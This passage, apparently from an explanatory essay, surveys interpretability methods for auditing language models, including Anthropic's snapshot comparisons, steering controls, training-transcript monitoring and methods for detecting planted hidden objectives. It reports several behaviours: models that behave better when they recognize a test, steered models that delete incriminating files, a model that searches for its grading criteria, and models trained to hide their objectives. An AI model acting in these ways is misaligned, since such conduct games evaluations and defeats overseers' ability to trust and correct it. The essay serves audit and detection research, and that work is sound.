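By this score, the two wider teachers account for more than half of the total on only 42 and 30 of 32,768 latents, respectively, about 0.1%. A DFC that reserves 5% of latents for each model would have labeled 1,638 latents in the same dictionary as exclusive to the teacher, regardless of the activations.

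Reserved latents don't depend on a norm cutoff, but scale still affects what they learn. Doubling one model's activations multiplies its squared errors by four, so training gives more weight to reconstructing that model's activations, and its exclusive latents take up more of the 200 active places.

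## A safety audit that compares training snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5

A company auditing its own model has an easier task than a researcher comparing Llama with Qwen, because it can save snapshots (copies of the network at different points in training) and compare them with one ordinary dictionary. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports on the model's safety tests, describes such an audit. Anthropic wanted to know what had changed inside the model during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

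### One dictionary for every snapshot

Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one post-training snapshot. One of its latents has the number 1,016,802, so the dictionary probably has more than a million. The researchers checked that reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots, then applied the dictionary to an early post-training snapshot and to the final model. For each latent j, they averaged its strength over all the tokens in a dataset and compared the two snapshots:

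change_j = (average z_j in the final model) − (average z_j in the early snapshot)

They ranked the latents by this change on several datasets. Four contained scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, for instance by blackmailing someone or sabotaging research. Others tested for sycophancy or asked for the model's opinions, and two served mainly as controls. The table gives the ranks of five latents on the tempting scenarios, with a dash for any rank outside the top ten:

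| Latent | Synthetic honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |
| Sexual roleplay | – | 4 | 9 | 1 |

Anthropic interpreted the first four latents as signs of evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that a scenario is a test. The honeypot column gives the cleanest evidence because its averages cover only the prompts. The other three columns also include the model's responses, so a latent for fake content could rise simply because the final model more often writes that a scenario looks fake.

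The last row is harder to explain. A latent for sexual roleplay rose more than any other on scenarios about financial crime. Perhaps it responds to roleplay in general, which would fit the other rows, but this is a guess. The top tens also include latents for word fragments and for colons in structured data. The researchers picked out four latents with a common theme after seeing the rankings, and the rankings alone can't show that this theme matters more than the rest.

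Activations hardly changed on ordinary pretraining documents. They changed a lot on generic chat questions, but mostly in latents for chat formatting. Two notable latents became less active on the tempting scenarios. One responds to mystical, often harmful AI personas, and the other to jailbreak attempts that describe misaligned AIs. Anthropic takes these decreases as a hint that the model's alignment really improved.

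### Steering with random latents as a control

A model that behaves well because it recognizes a test might behave worse in real use. To find out how much this evaluation awareness mattered, the researchers suppressed it by steering the model away from certain directions at every token. They tried 14 directions: the four latents above, six more latents with related meanings, and four differences between activations on contrasting prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one.

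On more than 80% of 100 honeypot prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without steering remarked that the scenario looked like a test, and it never took a misaligned action on any of them. Steering with each of the 14 vectors made such remarks significantly less common. Some vectors also led to misaligned actions, such as deleting incriminating files, on up to 8–9% of prompts. The older Claude Sonnet 4 took such actions on about 11% of prompts without steering.

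Strong steering in any direction might disrupt a model enough to make it misbehave, so Anthropic repeated the experiment with ten random latents, scaled to the same length as the chosen ones. These reduced the remarks less and never led to a misaligned action. This is good evidence that the choice of direction matters, though ten is a small sample. If a fifth of all latents could cause at least one misaligned action, a random sample of ten would still include none of them about 11% of the time. The researchers also tuned the steering strength by hand to get the largest visible effect without garbling the output.

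The effect of steering varied between tests. On 50 research sabotage prompts, steering produced one or a few misaligned actions, and on the financial crime scenarios it produced none. In longer conversations led by an AI auditor, suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" latent increased several kinds of concerning behavior, and the strongest effects were much larger than those of random latents. But in 1,000 unsteered responses from the early snapshot, the four main latents only weakly predicted which were misaligned. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness accounts for part of the model's good behavior, and that the model also improved in other ways.

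That conclusion doesn't require any one latent to be a real unit of the model. Fourteen different vectors had similar effects on the remarks, which suggests a group of related directions. In the opening section's terms, the experiment is stronger evidence for a block than for the individual components inside it.

### What a fixed dictionary can miss

The audit uses the same dictionary for both snapshots, so latents don't have to be matched across separate dictionary training runs, which give different dictionaries even when only the random seed changes. Latent 462,980, "fake or suspicious content", has the same encoder and decoder directions in both snapshots, so the change in its average strength is well defined.

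The same latent may still pick up different things in the two snapshots. Suppose that a latent measures how far an activation extends along the direction (1, 0), and consider four things that training could do:

| What happened | Early activation | Final activation | Latent's strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| An old feature became stronger | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 → 2 |
| An old feature rotated by 60 degrees | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | 1 → 0.5 |
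| A new feature appeared at a right angle | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 → 0 |
| A new feature appeared at an overlapping angle | (0, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 → 0.6 |

Only the first row gives the right impression. In the second, the feature seems to have weakened, although its strength is the same. The third row shows no change when there was one, and in the last row a new feature looks like an increase in an old one.

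*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) warns that a sparse autoencoder trained on one checkpoint works less well on another, and that drifting features can cause false positives when researchers compare models. Anthropic's check on reconstruction error makes large-scale drift unlikely here, but the average error can hide a rare new feature. If a feature appears on one token in 10,000 and makes up a tenth of the activation's squared length on that token, missing it raises the average error by only 0.001% of the squared length.

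A simple safeguard would be to train a second dictionary on the final snapshot and apply it to the early one. Features that arose during training might then get their own latents. One could also train a dictionary on whatever the first dictionary fails to reconstruct in the final snapshot.

### The 2026 system cards

Anthropic's February *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the same ranking across several post-training checkpoints. In scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, latents for AIs in science fiction became less active. Latents for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active in honesty tests, and one for spiritual and metaphysical content became more active across many kinds of test. Anthropic observed no particularly concerning patterns. Researchers read the top of each ranking by hand, so this finding covers only the largest changes, which probably would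 not include a rare new feature.

For the steering controls, Anthropic this time replaced random latents with contrasts unrelated to safety, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. One of four evaluation-awareness vectors moderately increased misaligned behavior in automated audits, while the others and the controls had much smaller effects. In three sets of tempting scenarios, misaligned actions stayed near zero with every vector. However, a tool that translates activations into text indicated that the steered model still often recognized the blackmail scenario as a test, so the experiment can't show how the model would act if it believed the scenario was real.

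By April, Anthropic was also using a fixed dictionary to monitor training. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, researchers chose latents for concepts such as deception and reward hacking, then recorded each latent's maximum strength on samples of training transcripts. They flagged a transcript if this maximum was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and filtered out harmless ones, such as fiction about deception, and people reviewed the most worrying groups. In one case, a latent for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched the file system for its task's grading criteria.

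A maximum over tokens is more sensitive to rare events than an average. But the method can find only concepts that have a latent and that someone thought to include. It also flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts for each latent, so the filtering has to be good.

### Attaching a new model to an atlas

A fixed dictionary works for snapshots because they share coordinates. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, extend the idea to models from different companies in three steps:

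1. Train one dictionary on the activations of four reference models together, with a shared code z and a decoder for each model. This is the atlas, and researchers label its latents once.
2. Run the new model on the same texts as the reference models, and fit a linear map D that predicts its activation h from their code, so that h ≈ Dz.
3. Train a second, smaller dictionary on the residual, h − Dz.

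The new model has a decoder but no encoder, and the code comes entirely from the reference models. The first two steps therefore measure how much of the new model's activations the reference models' features can predict. Wu and Che then search the residual, the part those features can't predict, for features that the reference models lack.

Wu and Che took five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and trained two atlases of 65,536 latents, one without Mistral and one without Qwen2.5. To test the method, they fine-tuned Mistral and Qwen to pursue three hidden objectives, such as promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse. They then ranked the residual latents by how much more active they were on transcripts showing the objective than on control transcripts. A latent for the planted objective ranked first for both models and across three seeds. With Mistral, the best such latent ranked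 12th on average in an ordinary sparse autoencoder and 9th in a crosscoder. They didn't train these alternatives for Qwen.

The comparison favors the atlas because its residual dictionary was trained on 360 transcripts chosen for the test, while each alternative was trained on 400 million tokens. An ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the same 360 transcripts might also have ranked the objective first. The ranking also requires examples of the hidden behavior, which an auditor may not have.

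A feature in the residual may also be present in the reference models. The atlas left an average of 59% of the variance per dimension unexplained for Mistral and 73% for Qwen. (Wu and Che also report a much lower figure of 12% for the fine-tuned Mistral, without explaining the difference.) Even for the reference models, it left between 31% and 53% unexplained. The residual therefore probably contains many shared features that the atlas failed to learn or that a linear map can't predict.

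Wu and Che argue that Qwen lies unusually far outside what the other models cover. Replacing Qwen's activations with the atlas's reconstruction changed its predictions about seven times as much when Qwen was left out of the atlas as when it was included. But leaving a model out raised unexplained variance slightly more for Mistral (from 35% to 59%) than for Qwen (from 53% to 73%).

Subtracting the six strongest residual directions reduced the planted behavior from 100% of responses to zero. The controls were harmless prompts, on which the rate was already zero before the subtraction. Random directions, as in the Sonnet 4.5 audit, would have been a better control, especially since Wu and Che acknowledge that the intervention can make answers generic.

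The choice of reference models also limits what an audit can find. If all four share a dangerous feature, it becomes part of the atlas, and a new model with that feature looks normal. Conversely, the residual for Qwen included a group of latents for law-and-order arguments about political unrest. Wu and Che note that the four reference models came from Western developers, and that this group might disappear if the atlas included models more closely related to Qwen.

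### Differences too small for a standard crosscoder

Narrow fine-tuning creates the opposite problem, because the two models are almost identical and shared latents crowd out the few that matter. The Delta-Crosscoder, which Kassem and colleagues designed for this case, adds a loss term for the difference between the models:

‖(h_B − h_A) − (D_B − D_A) z_Δ‖²,

where A is the base model, B is the fine-tuned model, and z_Δ is the code with all designated shared latents set to zero. The shared latents make up 20% of the dictionary but get a larger allowance of active latents than the other 80%.

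The quirk may barely show on ordinary text, so Kassem and colleagues had the base model answer 100,000 prompts and the fine-tuned model another 100,000, then ran both models on all the resulting texts. The fine-tuned model's answers can carry traces of what it learned in fine-tuning even when the prompts are unrelated. By default the team also trained on the fine-tuning data where available, but leaving it out didn't change the results qualitatively.

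For each of ten fine-tuned models, they took the three latents with the highest relative decoder norm and tested them by steering. The method found a latent tied to the trained behavior in all ten models. A crosscoder with designated shared latents found one in six. An ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder found one in five by one count in the paper and in four by another.

Kassem and colleagues use "false positives" for cases where the other methods missed something that was there. False positives are latents that look important but do nothing. The Delta-Crosscoder has quite a few of these, because in most models only the first of the three candidates had a systematic effect. Checking the extra latents takes little work when there are three candidates, but it would take a lot with three thousand.

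They also applied the method to two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative decoder norms stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal lengths, so no latent stood out. Most work on crosscoders lacks this useful test, but it's an easy one because identical activations leave no difference to explain. Comparing a model with a copy fine-tuned on harmless text would show whether the method can distinguish an important change from a trivial one.

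Steering with several of the latents also worked in the base model. For example, the latent behind broadly harmful advice made the base model give such advice too. Kassem and colleagues infer that the base model already had the capability but didn't normally use it. A latent can therefore account for what fine-tuning did even if it represents something the base model already had.

### How much depends on the analyst

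Two competent auditors could choose different layers, dictionary sizes or cutoffs and submit different reports on the same model. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how often this happens with a related kind of explanation, the circuit, which is a subset of a network's internal connections that supposedly produces a behavior. Circuits are one possible source for the documentation that the European Union's AI Act requires on how high-risk AI systems work.

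Mahale studied how GPT-2 small identifies which of two people in a sentence receives something. Mahale varied seven choices, including the method for finding the circuit, the way of switching off components and the measure of success, using only options from published software. Fixed rules then turned each circuit into a statement such as "early layers, distributed over many components". Of 15,840 combinations of choices, 7,561 produced a statement, and two of these statements chosen at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behavior to early layers, and the second most common attributed it to late layers.

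Standardizing the measure of success, the most influential choice, reduced disagreement only to 59.4%. Differences in circuit size caused some of the remaining disagreement. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only by which layers they pointed to, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The method detects something real, but it beats chance by less than one might hope. The circuits also weren't different descriptions of the same mechanism, because knowing which examples one circuit got right barely helped predict which examples another would get right.

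Mahale proposes a rule for deciding when an explanation is stable enough to file. The analyst lists all defensible choices in advance and runs the analysis with each combination. At a tolerance of 20%, the most common statement must come from at least 80% of the analyses, but in this study it came from 41%.

These figures are for circuits in one small model on one task, so they don't measure how stable feature comparisons are. But the same rule is easy to apply to those comparisons. At a tolerance of 20%, the Llama–Qwen findings on Chinese Communist Party alignment and American exceptionalism would pass, while the one on Taiwan, which appeared in only two of five runs, would not. A serious application would need many more runs and would vary the layer, the texts and the sparsity rule.

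### A check that needs no dictionary

An auditor can avoid most of these choices by comparing only the models' predictions. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares logits, the scores a model gives to all possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. At each position in a collection of ordinary texts, the method subtracts the base model's logits from the fine-tuned model's and records the 100 tokens with the largest increases. It then lists the tokens that were recorded at the most positions. A thousand texts with 30 positions each are usually enough.

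The method has no seed or sparsity penalty, and rotating a model's features doesn't affect it. Adding a constant to all of a model's logits would change neither its predictions nor the ranking at each position. The two models only need to share a tokenizer.

Kocher and colleagues tested it on a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 planted false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. One was that reward models like recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate is completely inappropriate. Further training had taught the model to hide these beliefs. The resulting tokens included "chocolate", "Kotlin" and "aluminum", and Kocher and colleagues could connect tokens to at least a third of the beliefs.

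But matching tokens to a known list is easier than guessing the list. "Kotlin" is a striking match for a belief about that programming language, while "math" would match something in most lists. A fairer estimate would subtract the number of matches produced by tokens from an unrelated fine-tuned model. In another test, an AI agent had to guess what a model's fine-tuning was about, and it did better with these tokens than without them. It also did better with them than with tokens from an earlier method based on average activation differences, even when the fine-tuning data included twice as much unrelated text.

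The choice of texts still matters. A planted belief about color words in Spanish answers left traces only when the texts included Spanish or other languages. A behavior that depends on a secret password might leave no traces on any text the auditor tries.

Anthropic used logits in a related way for Claude Sonnet 4.5, by generating text from

amplified logits = new logits + α (new logits − old logits).

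With α = 1, this doubles every difference between the two models. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the old model, amplification made the new model's responses mention more often, and often earlier in the response, that a scenario was a test. This supports the conclusion from the sparse autoencoder without relying on the same dictionary. It is probably the best evidence that the latents' common theme wasn't an accident of selection.

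### When an intervention is enough

A reasonable reply to all these worries is that an explanation can be useful without being unique, provided interventions confirm it. The effect of steering depends only on the vector researchers add, not on how a dictionary describes it. A company that wants to know whether its honeypot tests overstate a model's good behavior can learn a lot from the Sonnet 4.5 experiment without knowing the model's true features.

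This seems right for claims about what an intervention does, but the meaning of the effect is less certain. Anthropic acknowledges that the vectors might combine evaluation awareness with something closer to ethical restraint, although the prompts and examples behind them don't suggest it. Effects also depend on context. In Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that latents for rule-breaking actions made such actions more likely in some situations and less likely in others, perhaps because they also made the model detect that it was breaking a rule.

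The reply doesn't help with claims about absence. As with Llama and Qwen, steering one model can't show that the other lacks the feature, and no number of successful interventions on known latents rules out a dangerous feature that the dictionary never learned. The table sets out what four common audit claims need, in terms of the three questions from the opening section:

| Claim | What has to be determined | Evidence to ask for |
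|---|---|---|
| A difference exists | Nothing about individual features | Different predictions or activations on the same texts, by more than numerical noise |
| This feature changed | The matching | One dictionary or matched neurons for both models, a check that the direction means the same in both, and random latents as a control |
| This feature is exclusive | The features, the matching and the division | Similar results across seeds, dictionary sizes and sparsity rules, and a thorough but unsuccessful search for the feature in the other model |
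| No dangerous feature was added | All three, for every feature that could matter | A high detection rate for planted features as rare and weak as the feared ones, on texts that would activate them |

The Sonnet 4.5 audit makes a claim of the second kind and has most of the evidence it needs, but it doesn't directly check that the four latents respond to the same things in both snapshots.

### Most flags can be false even when errors are rare

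Claims that a feature is exclusive face a further difficulty, because shared features usually far outnumber exclusive ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fine-tuned model has 100 features that its base model lacks and shares 10,000 with it. A method finds 80% of the exclusive features and mislabels only 2% of the shared ones:

| | Number of features | Share flagged as exclusive | Flags |
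|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| Shared | 10,000 | 2% | 200 |

Only 80 of the 280 flags, or 29%, are right. If fine-tuning had added just 10 features, there would be 8 true flags and still 200 false ones, so 4% would be right. This may partly explain why so many of Gemma's chat-only latents were falsely labeled and why so many labels in the reserved parts of the Llama–Qwen dictionary were doubtful, although in those cases the training objectives also created false labels directly.

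A second test can remove most of the false flags. If it accepts 90% of the exclusive features and 5% of the shared ones, 72 true and 10 false flags remain, so 88% of the remaining flags are correct. This assumes that the two tests make independent errors. A second test that uses the same dictionary or texts as the first is likely to repeat some of its errors, so the improvement would be smaller.

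An auditor can estimate the number of false flags by comparing a model with a rotated copy of itself, as suggested earlier for Llama. To estimate the number of misses, the auditor must plant features and count how many the method finds. In the example, the second test raises the number of missed exclusive features from 20 to 28, and any missed feature could be the dangerous one.
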